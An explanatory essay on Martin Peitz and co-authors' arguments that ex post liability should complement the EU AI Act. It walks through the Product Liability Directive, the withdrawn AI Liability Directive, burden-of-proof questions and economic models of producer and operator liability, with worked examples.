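# Martin Peitz on how liability law should complement the EU AI Act

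## The authors' position and the EU rules it concerns

Martin Peitz, an economist at the University of Mannheim who works on digital markets, regulation and competition, has argued with the legal scholars Miriam Buiten and Alexandre de Streel that the European Union needs both ex ante regulation and ex post liability for artificial intelligence, and that neither can replace the other. Ex ante regulation sets the requirements a product must meet before and while it is on the market, such as testing, certification and documentation. Ex post liability obliges someone to pay compensation after harm has occurred. Buiten, of the University of St.Gallen, studies the regulation of AI and liability for it, and de Streel, of the University of Namur, studies regulation and competition policy in the digital economy. The three would make it easier for victims to prove their claims. They would also consider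 strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, for the people and firms that use AI systems, but only in particular sectors or applications.

### Three texts, 2021 to 2023

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) set out this position at greatest length in *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence*. They wrote the report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, which published it in March 2021. Google and Vodafone, both CERRE members, supported the project. CERRE states that the work is academically independent and that neither company is responsible for its contents.

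The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main regulation of AI systems, a month after the report came out. The authors therefore wrote about safety rules and certification in general, and gave the example of a certification procedure for AI in sensitive areas such as health. They were responding to earlier plans. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission had suggested stricter rules for "high risk" AI, including strict liability. In an October 2020 resolution, the European Parliament had asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk autonomous systems, and for a presumption of fault against operators of other AI systems. The authors' preference for strict liability in selected sectors is largely a response to that resolution.

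A shorter version, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022), followed in October 2022 and added the proposed AI Act to the analysis. This discussion paper was very probably written before 28 September 2022, when the Commission published two liability proposals, one to replace the EU's product liability law and one on fault-based claims over AI. The authors describe the product liability review as still to come, do not discuss the other proposal, and last consulted many of their online sources in August 2022.

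The journal article, *The law and economics of AI liability* (Buiten, De Streel and Peitz, 2023), came out in April 2023. Its abstract announces an evaluation of the two proposals but does not give the conclusions on either. The recommendations of 2021 and 2022 are therefore advice on the old product liability law and on a possible new regime for users of AI, not judgments on the Commission's drafts, even where the drafts resemble that advice.

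### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner injures the hand of a small child who is visiting its owner. In the authors' vocabulary the company that made the machine is the producer, and the owner is the operator, meaning whoever owns or uses an AI system. (The AI Act's nearest terms are provider and deployer. The 2021 draft of the Act used "operator" more broadly, for importers and distributors as well.)

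If the family sues the owner, EU member states usually apply fault-based liability. The family must prove that the owner was at fault, that the child suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. Fault means taking less care than a reasonable person would have. The manual for the Roomba, a popular robot vacuum, tells owners to supervise small children and pets while it cleans, and Buiten and colleagues would call an owner negligent for letting it run unwatched among small children. But if the owner was watching, had followed the manual, and could not have stopped the machine in time, the family cannot prove fault and the claim fails, even though the child's injury is the same.

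A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court takes as true unless the other side disproves it. It shifts the burden of proof, which is the duty to prove a fact, to that other side. With a presumption of fault, the family would prove the injury and its cause, and the owner would have to show that he or she had taken proper care. With a presumption of causation, the family would prove the carelessness and the injury, and the owner would have to show that the carelessness did not cause the injury. Some national laws already presume fault against building owners, employers and parents. The standard of proof is how convincing the proof must be. A legislator can lower the standard without moving the burden, and the authors prefer this for claims against producers.

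Under strict liability, the owner's care no longer matters. The family would need to show only that the child was hurt and that the machine caused the injury, though the authors warn that proving causation may remain a serious obstacle. Legislators tend to balance the advantage to victims by capping compensation or limiting the kinds of damage covered, and sometimes by making insurance compulsory. A victim whose losses go beyond those limits has to bring a fault-based claim as well.

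The rule that applies to the owner depends on the country. French law makes the keeper of a thing strictly liable if the thing played an active part in the damage. German law reserves strict liability for isolated cases such as motor vehicles and certain animals. An owner could therefore have to pay for damage involving a vacuum cleaner in France but not in Germany. Differences like this explain much of the authors' caution about an EU-wide strict liability rule for AI, which they describe as a sharp departure for several member states.

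The family can also claim against the producer. Li and Schütte, who write on AI liability in the EU, describe two options for victims: strict liability of the producer for a defective product, which EU law has harmonised since 1985, and otherwise, in most cases, fault-based liability under national law. To hold the producer strictly liable, the family must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that consumers may expect in the circumstances, which include its marketing. The authors point out that a company that sells a robot by promising free time invites customers to expect that it will work unsupervised, whatever else is in the manual. Because the victim must prove a defect, this regime is also less strict than its name suggests. Buiten and colleagues note in a 2022 footnote that some scholars consider it to be fault-based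 liability in reality.

### What each EU law was meant to do

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is ex ante regulation. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One way to qualify, which the authors describe from the 2021 draft, is for the AI system to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by existing EU safety legislation and must pass an assessment by an independent body before sale. The Act gives an injured person no claim to compensation, but its duties still affect liability because a court can consider whether a company broke them when deciding whether it was at fault.

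The Act added to existing EU safety law, and the rules for cars show how such law works alongside liability. Under the rules that the authors reviewed in 2021, a manufacturer needs a type approval before it can sell a vehicle across the EU, and the approval authority can demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. After sale, national authorities can order a recall. A separate directive requires every registered vehicle to carry insurance for harm to third parties, but each member state decides who is liable for an accident. The authors have this kind of combination of regulation, insurance and national liability law in mind when they suggest harmonising liability mainly where EU safety rules already exist.

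The Product Liability Directive (PLD) of 1985 was meant to let people injured by defective products recover damages from the producer without proving carelessness. It applies across all industries and predates most consumer software. Courts and scholars have read "product" as a tangible thing, so the directive covers a program on a DVD, but it is unclear whether it covers the same program as a download. The directive also judges defects as of the time the producer put the product into circulation. That made sense when producers lost control of their goods once they left the factory, but it makes less sense for a machine that receives software updates or keeps learning after it is sold.

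The Commission's 2022 revision addressed these points. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *European Commission Publishes Directive on the Liability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), manufacturers would be liable for defects that arise after sale while the product remains in their control, including defects due to updates. Courts could also presume a defect if a product broke mandatory safety requirements, which ties the ex post claim directly to the ex ante rules. The new directive, (EU) 2024/2853, replaces the old one for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

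The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was meant for claims based on fault. *AI Liability* (2024), a policy brief from the Freiburg think tank cep, treats disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causality as the proposal's two main elements. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence about it, according to a commentary on the legal publishing site JD Supra. The presumption would have helped a claimant connect the defendant's fault with the harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Proposes Reform on Liability Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the defendant could have rebutted it by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

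In the proposal's recitals, reproduced in *EU AI Liability Directive*, the Commission left the definitions of fault and causality to national law. The child's family would still have had to show that the vacuum's owner was careless by the standards of their own country. The disclosure rule would probably not have helped them either, since a household vacuum cleaner is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

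### Where AI leaves gaps in liability

Buiten and colleagues argue for changing liability law because harm caused by AI can be hard to attribute, not because they consider AI unusually dangerous. They expect AI systems to be generally safer than what they replace, and in 2021 they gave the example of robot lawnmowers, whose blades stop when someone comes near. But an AI system can act in ways that neither its maker nor its user foresaw, which may make it hard to trace an injury back to anyone's decision. They see difficulties in establishing fault, proving causation and dividing responsibility between producer and operator.

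Fault becomes uncertain because negligence depends on what a careful person would have anticipated. If nobody could have anticipated what the system did, the user can be at fault only for something else, such as poor maintenance or supervision. It is unclear, at least in some member states, whether merely switching the system on can be negligent. The problem is greatest for AI that advises people. Discussing medical software, Buiten and colleagues observe that doctors tend to miss diagnoses but seldom raise false alarms, while AI tools seldom miss a diagnosis but flag many healthy cells. A doctor who uses such a tool must either spend time checking every alarm or risk a claim for ignoring a correct one. The doctor may also face a claim for following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. It may therefore be safest for the doctor not to use the tool, even if the tool would reduce the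 total number of errors. The authors think that a doctor who relied on a certified and widely used tool, and could not easily have spotted its mistake, may not be at fault. Ex ante certification rules would then help to determine liability after harm occurs, although the patient could be left to seek compensation elsewhere.

Human supervision is a weak point. A driver who died in a Tesla in 2018 had been playing a game on his phone when he should have been monitoring the car. The authors conclude that more automation does not always mean more safety, because a system that still needs a human is safer than a human alone only if the human pays attention. Liability may be easier to decide for a fully autonomous system, because a court does not have to judge a supervisor's conduct.

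Causation can be hard to prove when an AI system is involved. Developers do not control a learning system in quite the way that car makers control how an airbag deploys. A broken part may show why an ordinary vacuum cleaner injured someone, but a robot vacuum that injures a child may show no malfunction. The child's family would then have to find out whether the cause lay in the original programming, later training or something about the room. The hardware, software and data may each come from a different company. The authors do not treat all of this as new, since cars also have many suppliers and the existing rules cope with them. They expect little from demands for explainable AI, because courts already decide cases about medicines with the help of experts, and a full explanation of an advanced system may be costly or impossible. They conclude that liability rules will have to work for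 opaque systems.

Of these problems, dividing responsibility is the hardest to solve with better evidence, because the answer can remain open even when all the facts are known. In 2019 a house in the United States burned down after a robot vacuum clung to a floor heater and caught fire. The machine was arguably defective because it failed to avoid the heater, but the owner arguably misused it by running it while the heater was on. The authors ask whether, if that was misuse, it would also be negligent to run the machine near a wall radiator. The answer depends on how much safety the law expects from the product, which no one has settled for AI. If every harmful act counts as a defect, the producer pays for all the harm and users have less reason to be careful. If the law accepts that a well-functioning system will sometimes cause harm, someone has to decide how often is too often, and victims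 of the accepted failures must seek compensation from the operator or bear the loss themselves.

Autonomy moves control from operators to producers, and Buiten and colleagues would make producers more responsible as a result. Operators would keep some responsibility because they still decide whether and where to use the system, keep it up to date, and benefit from it. The authors support these gaps with legal reasoning and individual accidents, some taken from news reports. They give no figures on how many claims fail, and they say that accidents with household robots appear to be rare. Their examples show that a court could have difficulty at each of these points, but not how often victims go uncompensated as a result.

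## The economic theory: why safety regulation does not replace liability

Liability compensates victims, and it also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will spend money to avoid it. Buiten and colleagues judge liability rules mainly by this second effect, though they acknowledge that fairness matters too. By their standard, a firm should add precautions as long as each extra euro spent on them prevents more than a euro of expected harm. Each further reduction in risk usually costs more than the last, so the best level of risk is rarely zero.

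If bargaining cost nothing, the law would not have to provide this incentive. A bystander and a car maker would agree on the right amount of safety whoever was liable, and liability would only determine which of them paid the other. Economists call this the Coase theorem. In practice, there are many potential victims, and most know little about the risk. Customers may put some pressure on firms, for example by avoiding a car known for running over dogs, but the authors cite the history of the tobacco industry as a warning against relying on such pressure.

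### Why each instrument needs the other

A firm takes too little care if it does not expect to pay for all the harm it causes. When accidents are rare, a firm that is short of money or likely to leave the market soon may never have to pay. If one accident would harm many people, the firm may close down afterwards. Some victims also never sue, because they do not know they could or going to court costs too much.

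If each victim suffers harm of 100 and only 60% claim, ordinary compensation costs the firm an average of 60 per victim, so it will not spend more than 60 to prevent each harm. To restore the incentive, each claimant would have to receive 100/0.6, about 167. Claimants would then get 67 more than they lost, while the other 40% of victims would still get nothing. A court that can award only the actual loss cannot make this correction, and a larger award does not help if the firm has no money.

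Ex ante regulation fills part of the gap because it applies before harm occurs and whether or not anyone sues. But a firm usually knows more about its product than a certifier does. If a certificate protected the firm from later claims, the firm would have more reason to hide problems from the certifier. Buiten and colleagues, who see the same danger in clinical tests of medicines, would therefore keep certified firms liable, so that a hidden defect can still cost the firm money after approval. Effective certification would reduce claims without replacing liability. The combination still works less well for a firm close to insolvency, which has little to fear from liability and may also mislead the certifier.

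Much of this reasoning predates AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the law and economics scholar Steven Shavell compared the two instruments by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. Firms' better knowledge of the risk favours liability, while their limited assets and the chance that they won't be sued favour regulation. Shavell concluded that most serious risks call for both. In a related model from the same year, a regulator who cannot tell dangerous firms from safer ones sets a single minimum standard, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. He also argued that compliance should not automatically protect a firm from claims, because a firm with that protection would have no reason to exceed the standard. This argument supports the authors'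 conclusion even if firms conceal nothing.

Buiten and colleagues also conclude that certification is more likely than liability to keep small firms out of the market. Certification often costs the same however much a firm sells, whereas expected damages rise with sales. Suppose certification costs €500,000 and expected damages are €20 per unit. Certification then costs €500 per unit for a firm that sells 1,000 units and €5 per unit for a firm that sells 100,000, while expected damages are €20 per unit for both. A legislator could subsidise certification for small firms, but paying their damages would weaken their incentive to be careful. Buiten and colleagues see little reason for liability rules that apply only to large firms, but such a limit may make sense for regulation where harm can grow faster than the number of users, as on social networks.

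They give no figures for either cost, and the result of the comparison could be different in some markets. Certification may raise demand by making customers more confident. In their later paper, Buiten and colleagues add that liability can itself be a barrier to entry if a start-up could not survive a large claim.

### How much a careless firm should pay

The authors compare fault-based and strict liability using a model with one firm and one possible failure. The failure would cause harm X. Its actual probability is p₀, and its probability would be p∗ if the firm took the right amount of care.

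In their example, X is €1 million, p₀ is 5% and p∗ is 1%. The firm's carelessness has added four percentage points of risk and therefore €40,000 of expected harm, which is (p₀ − p∗)X. Under fault-based liability, the firm should expect to pay this amount. But it pays only if the failure happens, which has a probability of p₀, so the award after a failure must be larger:

(p₀ − p∗)X / p₀ = (5% − 1%) × €1 million / 5% = €800,000

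If 1,000 firms behaved like this, about 50 would have a failure, compared with 10 if they had all been careful. Carelessness would account for 40 of the 50 failures, but nobody could tell which 40. Damages under the formula are therefore four fifths of the harm in every case.

Under strict liability, the firm pays the full €1 million after any failure. Even so, it has the same reason to be careful. Write C(1 − p₀) for the cost of keeping the probability of failure down to p₀. The firm then chooses p₀ to minimise one of these totals:

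- Strict liability: p₀X + C(1 − p₀)
- Fault-based liability: (p₀ − p∗)X + C(1 − p₀)

The totals differ only by p∗X, which the firm cannot change. Under either rule, the firm therefore does best at p₀ = p∗, where X = C′(1 − p₀), meaning that the cost of a little more safety equals the harm it prevents. In the example, the firm keeps improving safety until removing another percentage point of risk would cost more than €10,000.

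The rules still differ in what a careful firm pays. At a failure probability of 1%, it expects to pay €10,000 under strict liability and nothing under fault-based liability. Strict liability therefore makes the firm count the harm that remains despite proper care, which may lead it to do less of a risky activity. The authors use this to explain why most legal systems impose strict liability for driving. But strict liability can also discourage a useful activity, since a firm may pay for all the harm from an AI diagnostic tool without receiving all the benefit. It also gives victims less reason to be careful when they could help prevent an accident.

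The authors think the case for strict liability is strongest when failures are rare and affect many people together. If a firm sells many products that fail independently, a court or regulator can compare the number of accidents with the number that proper care would produce. It cannot do this for an AI security system that fails once and exposes everyone's data to hackers. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the harm. But firms are also most likely to close down without paying after such failures. Strict liability may be easier to apply in these cases and still deter too little, which strengthens the argument for ex ante rules. Compulsory insurance could help pay the victims, but the authors warn that it would reduce the firm's incentive to prevent harm.

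### Can a court know the probabilities?

The €800,000 award depends heavily on estimates. If the court put the actual probability of failure at 2% instead of 5%, the award would fall to €500,000. If it put the optimal probability at 2% instead of 1%, the award would be €600,000. Buiten and colleagues acknowledge that courts will have difficulty applying the formula and that nobody can assign a probability to a type of failure that nobody has imagined.

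The effect of an error about p∗ depends on its direction. If the court can observe p₀ but sets p∗ too low, the firm pays too much after a failure but still has the right incentive to be careful. If the court sets p∗ too high, the firm can relax to that level and pay nothing. An error about p₀ changes how much the firm saves by reducing risk. If the court assumes a 5% risk whatever the firm has done, removing a percentage point of risk saves the firm €8,000 in expected damages instead of €10,000, so it has less reason to improve.

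Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, give reasons to expect such errors. A court would have to know how much extra investment improves an AI system's accuracy and what the improvement is worth, and producers are likely to know this better than anyone. Finding out how much a producer invested may also be expensive. The standard would probably have to be vague because the technology changes quickly, so producers could not be sure what a court would require.

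The formula also differs from ordinary negligence law, in which a victim who proves fault and causation normally recovers the whole loss. Buiten and colleagues recognise this. They would award full damages where a court can observe fault directly and cheaply, and reduced damages where it infers fault from probabilities. A victim in their example would bear €200,000 of the loss even though the firm was careless. The proof that both rules produce the same care therefore applies to an unusual version of fault-based liability. It also assumes that the firm can pay, that victims claim, and that the court has good estimates.

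Ex ante rules could improve those estimates. Buiten and colleagues expect requirements on transparency, data and record-keeping to make liability more effective. Test results and operating records could help a court estimate how risky a system was, and a technical standard could help it judge how safe the system should have been.

### When two parties must both take care

A self-driving car needs reliable sensors and sound software, which may come from different firms, and a problem with either can cause a crash. Buiten and colleagues also mention the Boeing 737 Max, in which a faulty sensor reading triggered the automatic anti-stall software. If a court cannot establish who was careless, dividing the damages equally can leave each firm with too little reason to be careful.

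Suppose first that either firm could prevent the harm alone. A precaution that costs €1,000 and prevents €1,500 of expected harm is worth taking. But if the firms split the damages equally, each would save only €750 by taking it, so neither does. The law can solve this by making the firm with the cheaper precaution liable for all the damages. If the firms can bargain easily, the law can make either one fully liable, since that firm will pay the other to act if that is cheaper.

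Making a single firm liable does not work if both firms have to be careful, because that firm would need to pass some of the liability to the other by contract, and each would then face only part of the cost of an accident. In the paper's example, the probability of an accident is 3% if both firms take care and 5% if either does not, and the harm is €1 million. One firm's carelessness therefore adds €20,000 of expected harm, but only €10,000 to that firm's own expected costs if the two split the damages equally. A sensor maker would refuse to spend €12,000 on precautions, even if the software firm needed to spend only €5,000 and the total of €17,000 was less than the €20,000 of expected harm prevented.

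The authors suggest charging each firm for all the added risk. After an accident, each would pay (5% − 3%) × €1 million / 5%, or €400,000. A 5% chance of paying €400,000 costs €20,000 on average, so each firm bears the full expected cost of its carelessness. Together they pay €800,000, which is less than the €1 million harm. Making each firm pay the full €1 million would also give both enough incentive, but the victim would receive twice the loss.

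The total stays below the harm only if p∗ is more than half of p₀. With the 5% and 1% from the earlier example, each firm would owe €800,000 and the victim would receive €1.6 million. The larger awards also do not lead firms to take precautions if they distrust each other. If the sensor maker expects the software firm to be careless, the accident probability will be 5% whatever the sensor maker does, so it does not spend money on precautions. To address this, the authors propose that firms keep evidence of their precautions and that any firm unable to produce it bear full liability.

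They go further and argue that splitting the damage always produces too little care when firms can choose how much to spend. This seems too strong. In their example of two equally efficient firms, one firm's spending helps only if the other matches it, so both must spend more to make the product safer, but the calculation counts only half of that cost. When the full cost is included, each firm pays half of it and saves half the damages, so an equal split can work if the firms trust each other. The problem remains if their costs differ, or if one firm's extra spending would reduce the risk by itself.

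### Who should be liable, the producer or the operator?

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, would rely on liability much more than Buiten and colleagues would. Writing about the draft AI Act, they accept that society may ban some AI systems, but they would replace the complex rules for high-risk systems. For AI that is continuously updated, producers and operators would share a duty to correct unlawful results quickly. They also object to the draft's requirement that training data be complete and free of errors. They consider it unrealistic, partly because data go out of date and because privacy and copyright law make some data unavailable.

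They would divide liability according to the source of the data problem and how often the system changes. In their example of a parking garage that reads number plates, the producer should update the system if a country changes its plate design, while the garage should bear the loss if someone gets in with a fake plate. For a chatbot that learns from its users, they would make the producer and the operator jointly liable for data manipulation.

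Under this approach, regulators do not have to specify in advance how to build a safe system. But Kretschmer and colleagues do not address firms that cannot pay or victims who do not sue, the main reasons Buiten and colleagues give for ex ante rules. They also worry that heavy liability for producers would favour large firms, so they do not share the view that liability is the smaller barrier to entry. Their joint liability could weaken incentives, as in the two-firm example, depending on how a court divides the damages. They also would not let a producer use contracts to pass its duty to correct the system on to operators, whereas Buiten and colleagues rely on contracts to move liability to whoever can prevent harm at the lowest cost.

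An operator may not be that person, even when the law requires human supervision. Botero Arcila (2024), in *AI liability in Europe*, also wants liability to complement risk regulation, but questions whether supervisors have the control the law expects of them. People struggle to concentrate on a monitoring task for more than 20 to 30 minutes. They may accept a wrong recommendation because it comes from a machine, or reject a good one after seeing the machine make a mistake. Botero Arcila argues that liability misses its purpose if it falls on a supervisor who cannot prevent the harm. In the model, such a supervisor's effort barely changes p₀, so holding the supervisor liable adds little safety.

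Some of the research that Botero Arcila reviews suggests that supervision can help. Child-welfare workers in the United States corrected for a glitch in a risk score because they could see the underlying records, and some studies have found that people defer less to machines when they have to answer for their decisions. Some operator liability could therefore help if the operator has the information and the time to act on it.

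Two recent models formalize this division of liability. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a producer chooses how accurate to make an AI adviser, and an operator decides how much effort to put into judging whether a risky decision is worthwhile. If the operator understands the system's accuracy and can pay for any harm, making the operator fully liable gives the best result. The operator will pay more for an accurate system because it reduces expected damages, so the producer has a reason to invest in accuracy even though it is not liable.

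The result changes if operators trust the system too much. They then put in too little effort, and the producer may choose too little or too much accuracy, depending on how improvements affect operators' beliefs. Making the producer share liability can help, but it can also make operators less careful. Obidzinski and Oytana find no division of liability that is best in every case.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume instead that operators cannot see how much a producer has invested in accuracy. A producer that is not liable then invests nothing, because it cannot charge operators for an improvement they cannot detect. Producer liability corrects this, but an operator who can pass the cost of a mistake to the producer may check the AI's recommendations less carefully. Operators still have some reason to check because they fear for their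 reputation, and in some cases this fear makes them too cautious.

De Chiara and colleagues find that, for high-risk decisions, operator liability can be better than producer liability only when it leads operators to check an AI system that needs checking. With the values in their numerical example, their formulas imply that a liable operator would check a favourable recommendation if the AI had between about a 14% and an 89% chance of being reliable. Below that range the operator would not take the risk, and above it the operator would follow the AI without checking. Producer liability becomes the better rule once the technology is accurate enough, so the best rule may change as AI improves. For low-risk decisions, producer liability is always better in their model.

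Both models are theoretical, and their results differ mainly because of different assumptions about what operators know. De Chiara and colleagues also find that operator liability works best when they assume that everyone can observe the system's accuracy. This suggests another use for ex ante regulation. If certification gave operators reliable information about accuracy, producers could charge more for safer systems, and operator liability would then encourage investment as well as checking. A certifier that knows less than the producer could provide only part of this information, so there would still be a reason to keep the producer liable.

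## The legal analysis: disclosure, proof and the scope of liability

A liability rule has little effect if victims cannot prove their claims. Buiten and colleagues illustrate this with an AI tool that may deliver a wrong diagnosis without obviously malfunctioning. Suppose the tool overlooks a tumour on a patient's scan, her doctor relies on the result, and her treatment starts a year late. She can sue the company that made the tool, the hospital that used it, or both.

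### Proof against the producer

Under the 1985 PLD, the patient must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Her medical records may be enough to prove the damage. To prove a defect, she may have to show that the error came from a flaw in the tool, since even a sound tool will miss some tumours. She must then show that the flaw delayed her treatment, while the producer may blame the doctor. Proving the defect and the causal link is likely to require experts, and the authors warn that the cost may deter people from suing. National courts have found ways to help claimants, such as ordering producers to disclose evidence, so her chances depend partly on the country.

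Buiten and colleagues would not reverse the burden of proof, because they think doing so would shift too much risk to manufacturers and break sharply with the directive's principles. They add that AI systems may record their own operation, which could give victims better data about an accident than ordinary products do.

They would lower the standard of proof instead. If the patient's evidence made a defect 60% likely, she would lose in a court that required near certainty but win in one that required only that a defect be more likely than not. With no evidence, she would lose in both courts, whereas under a reversed burden she would win unless the producer proved its case.

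A lower standard of proof therefore helps only a victim who can obtain some evidence. The authors suggest that legislators could combine it with duties to disclose evidence, rules that shift the cost of expert advice, and, where data protection law allows, requirements to log how a system operates. They present these measures as optional, but the patient would probably need disclosure, because she cannot use recorded data that the producer withholds. The authors do not specify how far the standard should fall.

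The 2021 report by Buiten and colleagues is inconsistent about medical cases. In the healthcare section, they call it prudent to reverse the burden of proof for fault, causation or both, because a patient's claims against the doctor, the hospital and the producer may otherwise all fail. Later they advise against a reversal in product liability, although their example there is also a wrong diagnosis. The two passages would be compatible if the reversal applied only to doctors and hospitals, but they do not explain this, and they do not repeat the healthcare recommendation in 2022.

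### Articles 9 and 10 of the 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council (2024), in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, also stopped short of a full reversal. The new law covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which left products marketed on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

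Under Article 9, the patient can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence once she has brought her claim and presented enough facts to make it plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the producer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

Under Article 10, she must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect if the producer fails to disclose the evidence or if she proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The second presumption is unlikely to help her because, as the authors noted, a wrong diagnosis may look like any other result.

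A further presumption is more useful. If the patient still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the producer can try to rebut the presumption. This in effect lowers the standard of proof in complex cases, which is close to what Buiten and colleagues recommended. The articles do not define "likely" or "excessive", so the presumption's effect will depend largely on how national courts interpret these terms.

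The directive neither shifts the cost of experts nor requires logging. Producers must disclose only evidence at their disposal, so a producer that kept no logs may have nothing to hand over. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker noted this gap in the Commission's 2022 draft and proposed extending the disclosure duty to evidence that the producer was legally required to keep. The final text does not include this change.

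Article 13 also prevents the producer of a defective tool from reducing what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor should have noticed the tumour. The producer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

### Breach of the AI Act, and compliance with it

Suppose the producer trained the tool on too few scans from women, in breach of the AI Act's requirements for training data. Under Article 10 of the new PLD, the court must presume a defect if the patient proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. A rule on training data could well qualify, but a duty to register the system probably would not. Once she has established the defect, the court must also presume causation if the damage is typical of such a defect, as a missed tumour in a female patient would be. Proof of the breach could therefore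 lead the court to presume both the defect and causation.

Compliance does not give the producer equivalent protection. Under Article 11, the producer escapes liability if the legal requirements caused the defect, but not merely because it met them. A court must take relevant safety requirements into account, but can still find an approved tool defective. This is consistent with the paper's argument that certified firms should remain liable.

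Hacker would give compliance more weight. Where technical standards exist, he would let them define what counts as a defect, or at least protect producers that meet them. Producers would know in advance what the law required, but Shavell's objection to protecting compliant firms would apply.

### Software, and how often a product may fail

Buiten and colleagues recommended that software should count as a product however the customer receives it. An error in an insulin app can injure a patient whether the app came on a disc or as a download. The European Parliament and Council adopted almost all of this proposal. Article 4 of the directive lists software as a product, although the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive would cover the diagnostic tool even if the hospital had downloaded it.

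Buiten and colleagues also proposed judging a defect by the failure rate of all systems that run the same algorithm. A court would ask how often the tool misses tumours, instead of whether it should have found this one. They consider it misleading to compare an AI system with a careful human, because the system can make mistakes that people would easily avoid and still make far fewer mistakes overall.

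Suppose that among 10,000 patients with tumours, doctors working alone miss 500 and doctors using the tool miss 200. The tool helps patients, but it could still be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the number to 100. Nobody could tell which of the 200 patients the better design would have helped. Under the paper's economic formula, each of the 200 would receive half of her loss. Under ordinary liability law, a patient would have to prove that the defect caused her own injury, so defining a defect as a failure rate can make causation harder to prove. The new presumption of causation could help her, since a missed tumour is typical of a tool that misses too many.

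Under Article 7 of the 2024 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive does not make the failure rate the test, but courts must consider all the circumstances, including a product's ability to keep learning, so they could use failure rates as evidence. They must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The patient could argue that a cancer-screening tool is such a product, which would bring attention back to the single error.

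The paper also leaves open what failure rate is acceptable. Hacker, who agrees that courts should assess the whole system, proposes that they presume a defect if a system performs worse than humans on average. The producer could rebut this by showing that the system still improves safety, perhaps by reaching patients who would otherwise get no diagnosis, and that no reasonable alternative design was available. A system that outperforms humans would also be defective if the producer had rejected a reasonable safer design. Under this test, a producer could not defend the 200 missed tumours simply by pointing to the 500 that doctors miss.

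Buiten has since proposed, on her own, strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty component, and a test closer to negligence for design defects, under which a court would weigh the benefits of a safer design against its costs. The three authors had considered a similar division and worried that it would weaken producers' liability for AI, because most AI defects are likely to be in the design. Buiten also doubts that consumer expectations are a good test, because people may trust AI too much or too little. She would give more weight to regulatory standards, which, unlike the expectations test, can reflect a comparison of costs and benefits.

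### Three options for the hospital's liability

The PLD applies to producers and others in the supply chain, so the patient's claim against the hospital depends on national law, which usually requires fault. Buiten and colleagues discuss three ways the EU could change this.

One option is a higher duty of care, with the law specifying how operators must choose, maintain and supervise AI systems. Legislators would have to decide when a doctor may rely on a diagnostic tool, which is difficult because the tool is meant to take over part of the doctor's judgement. Peitz and his co-authors suggest labels, similar to EU energy labels, that tell users how much supervision a system needs. These could also guide courts, but producers might avoid making more autonomous systems to limit their liability, even if those systems would be safer. The patient would still have to prove that the hospital breached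 its duty and that the breach caused the harm, and national courts would probably interpret the duty differently.

Alternatively, the law could presume fault, causation or both, and leave the hospital to disprove them. The authors think victims might prefer this even to strict liability, especially if causation were presumed. But a court would still need to know what proper supervision was, which becomes harder to define as systems become more autonomous.

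The remaining option is strict liability. The patient would receive compensation even for an error that no supervisor could have caught. Nobody would have to litigate the hospital's fault, and results would be more predictable across the EU. The authors compare this with liability for animals, children and employees, who also act independently of the person responsible for them. Their main reservation is that strict liability is often justified by an unusual danger, whereas a diagnostic tool may be safer than a doctor working alone.

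### Articles 3 and 4 of the AILD

The AILD was closest to the option of presuming fault or causation, but its presumptions were narrower. Hacker describes how they would have worked had the proposal become law. Article 3, on disclosure, applied only to high-risk systems, which would include the diagnostic tool if it needed an independent assessment before sale. The patient would first have asked the producer or the hospital for evidence. If they refused and her claim was plausible, she could have asked a court to order disclosure, even before suing. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

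In a fault-based claim, the patient has to show that the defendant's carelessness led to the wrong result and that the wrong result led to her injury. Article 4 of the AILD would have presumed only the first link. She would still have had to establish the breach and prove that the missed tumour caused her injury, and the court would have had to find it reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the result.

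The presumption would have applied against the producer of a high-risk system only if the producer had breached particular AI Act duties, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. A producer that met these duties would have avoided the presumption, so compliance would have offered more protection than it does under the 2024 PLD. The patient could still have tried to prove her whole case under national law.

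The presumption would have been much weaker against the hospital. Hacker points out that supervision happens after the tool produces its result, so a hospital that had failed to supervise the tool as the AI Act required could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the result would have been the same anyway. The patient's main difficulty is to prove that a careful doctor would have corrected the result, and Article 4 did not address this. One of the proposal's recitals even suggested that presumptions were unnecessary where a person made the final decision. The AILD might therefore have given the patient little help against the hospital in the authors' own example.

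### Sector-specific or horizontal rules

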